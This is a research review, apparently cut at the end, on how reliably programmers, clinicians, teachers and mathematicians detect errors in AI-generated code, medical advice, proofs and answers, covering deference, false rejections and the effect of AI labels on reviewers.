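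A visible failure may also have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a task in which the agent's code had failed the supplied tests. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six participants had that second sequence, so the evidence is weak.

### Programmers judging AI-written checks

If reading a whole program takes too long, a reviewer could instead read a short statement of what the program should do and have the computer check the program against it. One such statement is an assertion, a line of code that reports an error when a result breaks a stated rule. This approach works only if people can tell whether the assertion itself is correct.

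In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. For each of ten short functions, assumed to be correct, participants judged whether an AI-written assertion accurately described the function's behaviour. Half the assertions were wrong. Participants accepted 51.0% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26.1% of the right ones. These rates give a d' of 0.6 and a c of +0.3, so the programmers distinguished right from wrong only weakly and leaned towards acceptance. The Estonian school students who judged ChatGPT's puzzle solutions had almost the same values, though the two tasks have little in common.

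The averages conceal large differences between functions. Kaufman and colleagues picked out three functions on which the participants' success with the right assertion differed most from their success with the wrong one, and two on which it differed least:

| Function | Wrong assertion accepted | Right assertion rejected |
|---|---|---|
| common | 90% | 8% |
| has_close_elements | 82% | 23% |
| match_parens | 18% | 82% |
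| any_int | 25% | 18% |
| choose_num | 40% | 39% |

Nearly everyone accepted both assertions for "common", and most people rejected both for "match_parens", so participants did not tell the right assertion from the wrong one for either function. The same people could appear gullible or overcautious depending on which of these functions a researcher chose. Each figure comes from only about 14 judgements, but the difference between 8% and 82% is too large to be due to chance.

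The function "common" returns a sorted list of the items that two lists share, with each item appearing once. The wrong assertion compared this result with a list that still contained duplicates. If one list contains the number 1 twice and the other contains it once, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion fails. One example with a repeated number would have shown this. The wrong assertion for "any_int" was easier to catch because it left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers, and participants could find this omission by comparing the assertion with the function line by line.

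Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. In the coding-agent study, by contrast, better programmers fixed more defects. This may be because skill helps more with devising tests and repairing code than with judging a single line, but the groups in that study were small, so its result could be due to chance.

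People who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* likewise spent longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they didn't (5.8 minutes). In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), students who spent longer on a code completion tool's suggestions did better on questions that tested their attention. None of these comparisons shows that extra time causes people to find more errors, because confirming and repairing a fault also takes time.

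Programmers appear more likely to accept incorrect code when it is more complex. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, however, complexity did not explain why wrong assertions were harder to judge than right ones.

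### Correct code that reviewers turn down

In ordinary software projects, reviewers may reject working code because it is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions or changes more than it needs to. Counting these decisions as false rejections would make reviewers look much worse at judging correctness than they are.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models had written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as a set of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half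 of those that passed, depending on the model.

To find out how strict the maintainers were in general, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already accepted, without saying which patches came from people. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would still not have been merged.

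The adjustment is rough. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR's confidence intervals do not include. The review also differed from normal practice because maintainers could not use their usual automated checks and were judging old fixes by present-day standards. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high.

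Maintainers chose one of three main reasons for each patch they rejected: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, which includes wordy code and departures from the project's standards. The first two reasons concern correctness. Only a rejection for correctness suggests that the tests missed a fault, because code can work correctly and still be poorly written. METR found both kinds of rejection, in proportions that varied between models. Patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than those of its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional faults among those that passed. A larger share of Claude 4 Opus's patches had only quality problems.

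Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%, although only 68% were accepted, so at least half of the rejected human patches were nearly good enough. The 32% rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often maintainers mistake correct code for incorrect code. Many AI patches had larger problems. Across all of METR's benchmark problems, the share of the models' attempts that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would have merged. The gap was still 23.8 points when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success.

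METR also checked whether the tests failed good code. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. The check was small and the patches were not a random sample, but it suggests that SWE-bench Verified's tests were much more likely to pass a patch that maintainers would reject than to fail one they would accept. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found a much higher share of faulty tests, but only among problems that models often failed.

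The models in METR's study came out between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, and each had a single attempt with no feedback. Newer models might do considerably better, and so might the same models if they could respond to a reviewer's comments.

### Whether an AI label makes reviewers stricter

Many programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman's team asked 239 practitioners matched questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. 19.4% said they would withhold approval from a human-written change if they still had some doubt at the end of a review, and 43.9% said the same of an AI-written one. If they act this way, they should reject more AI code, both faulty and correct, but their answers may not match what they do in a review.

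Experiments have found smaller effects or none. In Singh's experiment, telling developers that code came from a person or from an AI had no detectable effect on what they accepted. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. They rated the code and its author lower when told that the author was junior, but not when told that the author had used AI. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the result may not apply to workplaces where AI is less familiar.

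Some people seem to prefer code they believe a person wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. They then told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. There were signs that participants tended to switch to the supposedly human fix, and some admitted that this was their reason, but most ignored the information. Because participants had to choose one of the two fixes, the experiment can't show how often they would have rejected a correct fix on its own.

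Labelling code as AI-written may also change how people read it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code with planted faults. When a label attributed part of the code to an AI, participants spent up to 60% longer looking at that part, though their eye movements suggested they read it no more closely. The researchers did not count how many faults participants found. Butler and colleagues did not report a detection rate either, but some of their engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

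## How reliable are experts?

Most of the checkers discussed so far were students, members of the public or programmers reading unfamiliar code. Specialists do much better on some material. In one project, programmers accepted only about 2% of faulty programs, but clinicians accepted more than half of the flawed answers to hard medical questions. Expertise seems to help most where a checker can settle a doubt, for example by finding an input on which a program fails.

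### Clinicians who disagree about what counts as an error

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed real hospital admissions to AI systems step by step. At each step, the AI saw only the evidence available by then and proposed tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. In a side study, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds reviewed the same 50 decisions about heart patients, each of which a language model had flagged as the AI's first error in that case. The annotators knew the patient's eventual diagnosis and judged whether the decision contained an error that needed correcting. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

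κ compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of annotators who give the same verdict, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would match if annotators answered at random, using each verdict as often as the group did overall. κ is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If annotators said "error" 60% of the time and "no error" 40%, random verdicts would match in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, and a κ of 0.28 would mean that about 65% of pairs agreed.

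If the annotators had each said "error" 90% of the time, the same κ would mean 87% agreement, because they would agree 82% of the time by chance. κ also tends to be low when the items are all of one kind. These 50 decisions probably included few that were clearly sound, so the annotators might agree better on an ordinary mixture of sound and flawed decisions. But the model's flags were unreliable. In the main study, three annotators rated each decision and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. They found an error in only 84 of the 150 flagged decisions.

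The annotators in the side study agreed even less on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm (κ = 0.16) and on whether it was unacceptable (κ = 0.04). Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians differ over which omissions matter, how long an action can wait and where moderate harm becomes severe. Annotators in the main study, whose agreement was measured on a related scale, Krippendorff's α, agreed more on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (α = 0.63) than on the clinical validity of individual decisions (α = 0.28).

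A simple model can estimate how often each clinician is wrong from how often they disagree. Suppose half of the decisions contain an error, and each clinician independently gives the wrong verdict with probability e. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is P = (1 − e)² + e². Chance agreement is 50%, which gives κ = (1 − 2e)². A κ of 0.28 then implies that each clinician is wrong about 24% of the time.

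If researchers use one of these clinicians as the reference, a checker who never makes a mistake will appear to be wrong 24% of the time. For a checker whose true error rate is r for both right and wrong decisions, the measured rate is

e + (1 − 2e) × r

A true rate of 10% becomes 29%, and a true rate of 30% becomes 39%. The noise makes both checkers look worse and roughly halves the difference between them.

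Taking the majority verdict of three clinicians would reduce the reference's error rate from 24% to 14%, but only if their mistakes are independent. A vote can't remove a misconception that most of them share, or find a single right answer when two treatments are equally defensible. Chen's team sent 23% of the decisions in its main study to a senior physician. Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the rest and changed the verdict in only 2% of those. However, they could see the annotators' scores and reasons, so this was not an independent check.

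### Physicians who edit AI drafts

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by planting errors. Biro and colleagues did so in a 2025 simulation, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

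According to the medical reference service epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to address an error adequately. Many therefore edited a draft without fixing the error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

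The physicians' failure rate of 65% to 75% is higher than the 52% of wrong puzzle solutions that Estonian school students accepted. But the physicians were answering messages and were not asked to judge each draft. The experiment also provides no false rejection rate, because a physician who rewords a correct draft has not necessarily judged it wrong.

In everyday practice, clinicians seem more selective. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that overall use was 19.4%. Drafts can go unused for reasons other than errors. The system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that received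 no reply, and a clinician may also ignore a draft because it is too long.

In a study of an AI system in African primary care, 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical record (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026, cited by Chen and colleagues). This figure doesn't measure how much good advice the clinicians turned down.

Review works better when the reviewer already knows what a text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who took part in the consultation can compare the note with what they remember. Omissions may still be hard to spot because nothing on the page marks them. They are also common in AI advice. In the hospital cases Chen's team examined, the failure physicians recorded most often was leaving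 out an urgent action.

### Expert verdicts on annotated errors

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues collected solutions in several fields, recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones and measured how well other experts did on some of them. The collection has five datasets:

| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws come from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions that apply theorems from mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 inserted errors into correct solutions |
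| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 198 advanced biology, chemistry and physics questions | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and specialists revised most of them |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, with arguments for and against each solution | GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers |

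The extended version of the paper gives expert scores for three of these datasets, which are enough to calculate the two error rates. Experts judged each sentence of the CELS arguments separately.

| What the experts judged | Flawed items accepted | Correct items rejected | Flaws correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2.2% | 0.9% | not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 8.4% | 6.6% | 59.6% |
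| Sentences about surgery | 10.3% | 8.5% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 13.3% | 1.2% | 86.7% |
| Sentences about law | 18.4% | 3.6% | 58.7% |
| Answers to medical questions | 55.6% | 8.1% | 34.4% |

The programmers' 2.2% is far below the 39% to 55% of errors that programmers missed in the studies described earlier. One likely reason is that Recchia and colleagues made them support every verdict, with a test that the program failed if they judged it wrong, or four tests that it passed if they judged it right. The problems came from programming competitions, which specify the required output exactly. The 2.2% also makes the programmers look somewhat more reliable than they were, because their own verdicts had helped the researchers find and correct mistakes in the reference.

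The new experts' scores for surgery, Lojban and law leave out the hardest cases, which are the 16% to 20% of sentences that the original reviewers disagreed about. The surgery score is also for the majority verdict of three clinicians, so one clinician alone might do worse.

The researchers made the medical set hard by choosing questions so that GPT-4 answered 80% of them wrongly. GPT-4's long answers usually commented on all five options. The clinicians who annotated the dataset could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but their own answers matched the key only 51% to 59% of the time. The table shows how a separate group of clinicians did on the 222 questions that the researchers considered reliable. Their d' was about 1.3 and their c about +0.8, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent but leaned strongly towards accepting answers.

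Two annotating clinicians chose the same answer to a medical question 61% of the time, a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51. With five options, they would agree about 20% of the time by chance. The same 61% on an evenly split yes/no question would give a κ of 0.22, so κ values from different kinds of question are hard to compare.

Partway through the annotation, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of these questions. The one clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the answer key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other nine, who together gave a second set of answers, agreed with the model 54% of the time both before and after. They may have found its wrong answers convincing even when they knew most of its answers were wrong.

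### A right verdict without the right reason

The last column of the table matters because a checker can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. One flawed program in Python650 is meant to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. It skips any height equal to the one before, so if the tallest are 900, 900 and 800 metres, it prints only 900 and 800. The dataset includes an AI-written argument that the program is correct and that its check for repeated heights is unnecessary.

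Someone who rejected the program because it looked clumsy would be marked correct on a right-or-wrong test, but wouldn't know to fix the missing height. They would also reject working programs that looked clumsy. Recchia and colleagues therefore score the verdict and the explanation separately, using a language model to judge whether the explanation describes the same flaw as the expert's note.

Clinicians rejected 44% of the flawed medical answers and identified the recorded flaw in 34%, although the second figure covers fewer answers. The 34% may understate how often they found a real flaw, because an answer can have several and a clinician who describes one that the annotator did not record gets no credit. On the same dataset, the best language model identified the flaw in 80% of flawed answers.

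### Science questions that specialists get wrong

The science questions in *FindTheFlaws* come from *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), a set of four-option questions on which guessing would score 25%. Specialists in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

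These scores measure how well people answer questions, not how well they check solutions, but they show the limits of checking a solution by solving the problem independently. A specialist who gets 65% of the questions right and rejects every solution that differs from their own will reject 35% of the correct solutions. They will accept a wrong solution only if they made the same mistake.

This method gets less useful as models improve. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of higher-quality questions. Suppose a specialist is right 65% of the time, a model is right 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it will be the model about four times out of five. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real scores come from different selections of questions. But it means a specialist needs to find an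 error in the model's reasoning before treating a disagreement as evidence against the model.

GPQA Diamond Plus has suitable material for testing whether specialists can detect incorrect solutions. Twenty specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, worked on its solutions. The researchers asked for flaws subtle enough to deceive non-experts with internet search and a calculator. They also set aside seven questions because the specialists disagreed with the original authors.

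The 78.5% "expert baseline" that Recchia and colleagues report for this dataset comes from o3, and no human expert tried to find the flaws. The model was given both the correct and flawed solutions and had to locate the first error. It did not always match the specialists' notes, which suggests that people could also disagree about where a solution first goes wrong, even if they knew the right answer. The baseline for Modified TheoremQA comes from o3 in the same way.

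### How consistently people grade proofs

Graders of mathematical proofs must follow the whole argument, because there is often no final answer to compare with a key. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had people grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models, some for problems from leading mathematics competitions. Two graders marking the same proof agreed about 90% of the time.

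If the graders judged half of the proofs correct, 90% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.8. Under the simple model above for the clinicians, each grader would be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 24% for a clinician. Competition mathematics has established standards for a complete solution, while the clinicians had to weigh risks and delays on which reasonable people differ. But high agreement doesn't rule out errors that both graders miss. Research mathematics is also harder to check than competition problems.

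There is now so much AI-written mathematics that it is difficult to read it carefully. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). A sign error, which is a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, can be a single character in a long paper, but everything that follows from it may be wrong.

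Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, were withdrawn within a day, but this figure doesn't measure how many contained errors. If checking each manuscript took a week, one expert would need about 14 years to check all 722.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Many mathematics tests for language models check only the final answer, so a flawed solution can pass by luck. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails on almost any other fraction. Four of the 95 flawed solutions in Modified TheoremQA also reach the right answer despite serious calculation errors.

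Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, call such a solution a "false positive", which adds another meaning to a term that already has several. Their annotators read solutions step by step and looked for four kinds of fault:

- missing steps that the answer depends on
- faulty logic, such as misapplying a theorem or assuming something without justification
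- mistakes in calculation, which may cancel out
- misunderstanding a concept or the problem itself

Annotators could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer, so the count depended partly on their judgement of what was serious. Wang and colleagues found right answers with faulty reasoning in every model and problem set they examined, from school competitions to olympiads. Generating many solutions and selecting the best did not eliminate such solutions. The distortion was worst when a model got credit for one right answer among many attempts, since each attempt was another chance to be right by luck. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that models reached correct final answers more often than they wrote valid proofs.

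Solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, can distort the measured error rates of human checkers. If researchers score verdicts against an answer key, they will count a careful reader's rejection of the 16/64 solution as an error and count acceptance by someone who checked only the answer as correct. Researchers therefore have to specify whether checkers are judging the answer or the reasoning, and use reference verdicts that judge the same thing.

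In medicine, an AI system could make harmful decisions before it reaches the right diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found that in 55% of the hospital cases where an AI system's final diagnosis was acceptable, the system had earlier made at least one decision with the potential for moderate or severe harm. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 92% of hospital cases, but 35% of those included such a decision. These percentages are rough because the clinicians often disagreed about harm. Someone who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed all of these decisions.

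Experts also find it hard to agree on what is wrong with an argument whose conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues tested this with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but contained a fault in their reasoning. For most of these arguments, only one of the two programmers had noticed a fault. Their descriptions of the fault matched in 26% of cases, compared with 60% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. Readers have little reason to keep looking for a fault unless the conclusion is wrong, in which case they know there must be one.

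### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof assistant such as Lean can check the steps of a proof in place of a human reader. It catches missing steps, misapplied theorems and sign errors in proofs of any length. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with such proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

But Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, its natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The claim that two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero is false in ordinary arithmetic, but an author who writes it with Lean's natural numbers can prove it using 3 and 5. A reader who knows only ordinary arithmetic could read the formal statement without noticing the problem.

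People therefore still have to read the statement and every definition it relies on, and confirm that these match the original problem's meaning. They also have to check that the accompanying paper claims no more than the formal theorem establishes, and trust the software, which has had bugs. They usually have far less to read than the proof, but a short formal text can still be hard to judge. In a test by Kaufman's team, Python programmers accepted 51% of the wrong one-line assertions they saw.

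Mathematicians who know Lean well and take their time should do better than that. They can also test a formal statement much as a programmer tests code, by trying small cases whose answers they already know. Trying 3 and 5 in the example above would reveal the mistake. Clinicians can't test a decision about whether to send a patient home this way, because no formal statement captures everything that makes the decision right.

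## Why do people accept wrong answers, and when do they reject right ones?

A checker who can neither test a solution nor solve the problem still has to give a verdict. Some people then accept wrong answers because they defer to the model, while others reject right ones because they could not confirm them. One study can therefore find that people accept too many answers and another that they reject too many, even if the participants in both were equally unsure.

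### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions that participants could not answer from their own knowledge. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK, hired for the study, answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. About half the participants, chosen at random, also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

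Participants ended up favouring the right option on 74% of the questions, or 73% if they had the list. Someone who adopted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

Low pay does not explain this well. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question and offered a second wave of 39 participants another $15 for each right answer. People without the list scored 74% in both waves, while people with it scored 72% in the first and 75% in the second. The instructions also changed between waves, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the bonus made people better at checking.

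A score of about 75% can result from very different error rates. A participant who accepted all 48 answers would get 36 right, and so would one who caught four of the 12 wrong answers but rejected four of the 36 right ones. The average participant scored 74%, which means they rejected about as many right answers as they caught wrong ones. Scores in the group without the list were also close together, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or about two questions. Widespread deference would produce similar scores, because everyone who accepts every answer gets the same score.

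Participants picked up some signs of error. Between their first and last judgements, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong. But their confidence in wrong answers still rose, and it rose further during online research meant to expose the errors. A participant who ended up 65% sure of a wrong answer instead of 85% may have noticed a problem but would still count as having accepted the answer.

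### Treating a lack of contradiction as proof

When explaining their reasoning, many participants wrote that they had found nothing against GPT-4's answer, and they took this as support for it. One reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. Another could not settle a legal question and accepted the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

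Readers who research an answer and find nothing that contradicts it should become more confident in it, especially if their research was likely to expose an error. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and readers never find a contradiction for a right answer but find one for 20% of wrong answers. They would catch 5 of the 25 wrong answers, leaving 95 answers, of which 75 are right. Finding no contradiction should therefore raise their confidence from 75% to 79%. If they caught 80% of wrong answers, it should rise to 94%.

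Average confidence in the wrong answers should fall even when the search is weak. In the first example, it drops to zero for the 5 answers the search exposes and rises to 79% for the other 20, for an average of 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they probably gave too much weight to what they found. This is not certain, because there were only 12 wrong answers, and GPT-4 may have failed on questions where online sources also mislead people.

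One of the Lojban questions shows how research can seem to support an answer without testing it. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" and "scream". Looking up those two words would settle the question. GPT-4 also suggested checking that the opening phrase means "At the funeral, I", but both options contain that phrase, so a participant who checked it would have confirmed another true statement in GPT-4's answer without gaining any reason to prefer the option it chose.

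For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions it listed were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The experiment can't separate the two biases because both groups saw GPT-4's answer before they began their research, and nobody received the same answer from a person.

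People can resist a wrong answer when they come across a contradiction. In a preliminary experiment, 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat before choosing an answer. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the model's answer was wrong but the participant went on to choose the right one. In 40 of these, the participant had gotten the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. A model that gives consistent wrong answers would offer fewer such clues.

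### How much checking seems worthwhile

Deferring to a model can be a sensible way to get answers. In the preliminary experiment, participants were right 55% of the time before they used the chatbot, barely better than guessing, so they could expect to do better by adopting the answers of a model that was right 75% of the time. But deference is useless for checking the model, because people who defer accept every error.

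What a person believes about a model's error rate also affects how long it makes sense to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of revealing an error that is still hidden. A checker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected trouble later. The best checking time is then

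minutes of checking = κ × ln(q × L / κ)

Here q is the believed chance that the work contains an error, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing error, and L is the extra time lost if the error is missed rather than fixed immediately. If the result is negative, checking isn't worthwhile.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and L is 590. A checker who believes that 10% of drafts contain an error should spend about 12 minutes on each, and will miss 8% of the errors. A checker who believes the rate is 1% should spend less than a minute on each. If the true rate is 10%, the second checker will miss 85% of the errors. The second checker may be as skilled as the first and weigh checking time against missed errors just as carefully, but trusts the model too much.

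The model assumes that a checker recognises every error they come across and never objects to correct work, so it can't explain false rejections. Lijo tested it on AI reviewers, not people. When a reviewer was told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

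People also need some sign of which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw a model's answers with no indication of uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When the display showed how uncertain the answer was as a whole, they reported searching the internet for 40% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones.

### Fluent wording and ready-made answers

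Much of the evidence on the effects of wording, AI labels and simply having an answer available comes from tasks other than technical problem-solving. Participants rated chatbots, recalled details of films or corrected grades. The findings therefore suggest what might influence someone checking a technical solution, but do not measure how often checkers make mistakes.

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research in which users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

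Clear writing can be a clue to accuracy when people who write clearly also tend to know their subject. Language models can write equally clearly whether they are right or wrong, so the clue loses most of its value. Clear writing may explain why many physics students gave high marks to o4-mini's incomplete solution, but the study didn't compare it with a clumsily written version. Explanations can have a similar effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Explanations written by a language model made them rely more on the answers and detect fewer of the incorrect ones.

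Having an answer available also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The researchers asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI could ask for its advice, and in the fifth the advice appeared automatically. The table shows how often participants declined to answer.

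| Experiment | No AI | AI advice available | No AI, money at stake | AI advice available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, participants with AI advice answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. They also answered more questions, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have left blank. They were still much more confident, at 76 on a 100-point scale compared with 30.

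In the conditions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. This incentive led people to ask for optional advice less often. In the last experiment, the incentive also doubled the share of right answers among people who saw advice, from 7% to 14%, but this was still below the 27% among people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone who had had good experiences with AI could reasonably expect its advice to be better than a guess. The experiments show that people are less willing to withhold judgement when an answer is available, but they don't show how large this effect would be with a model that is usually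 right.

Many error-detection studies allow only Yes or No, so a checker who would have said "I can't tell" has to pick one. These studies therefore can't record this reluctance to say "I don't know".

### Severe and lenient AI verdicts

Being told that an answer came from an AI can also influence people who have everything they need to find the right one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each, with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair grade by counting the correct parts. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, making the proposal too harsh, and 2 for the others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a human colleague or an AI system.

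A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. When the proposal was too harsh, teachers were 1.38 points away on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. That distance was about 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The researchers detected no effect among teachers of science, technology and mathematics, although the comparison between subjects was uncertain.

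In this experiment, teachers judged another grader's verdict rather than a solution. The difference matters when a person checks solutions with an AI grader, because deferring to a grader that wrongly marks a correct solution as incorrect leads to a false rejection. Deference to AI leads to a false acceptance only when the AI presents an incorrect solution as correct.

An AI label can also lower people's opinion of a piece of work. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions labelled as ChatGPT's work less relevant and less well worded than those labelled as human-written. The differences were small, and the students were rating quality, not correctness. In experiments with programmers, AI labels had little or no effect on how they judged code.

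### When errors become rare

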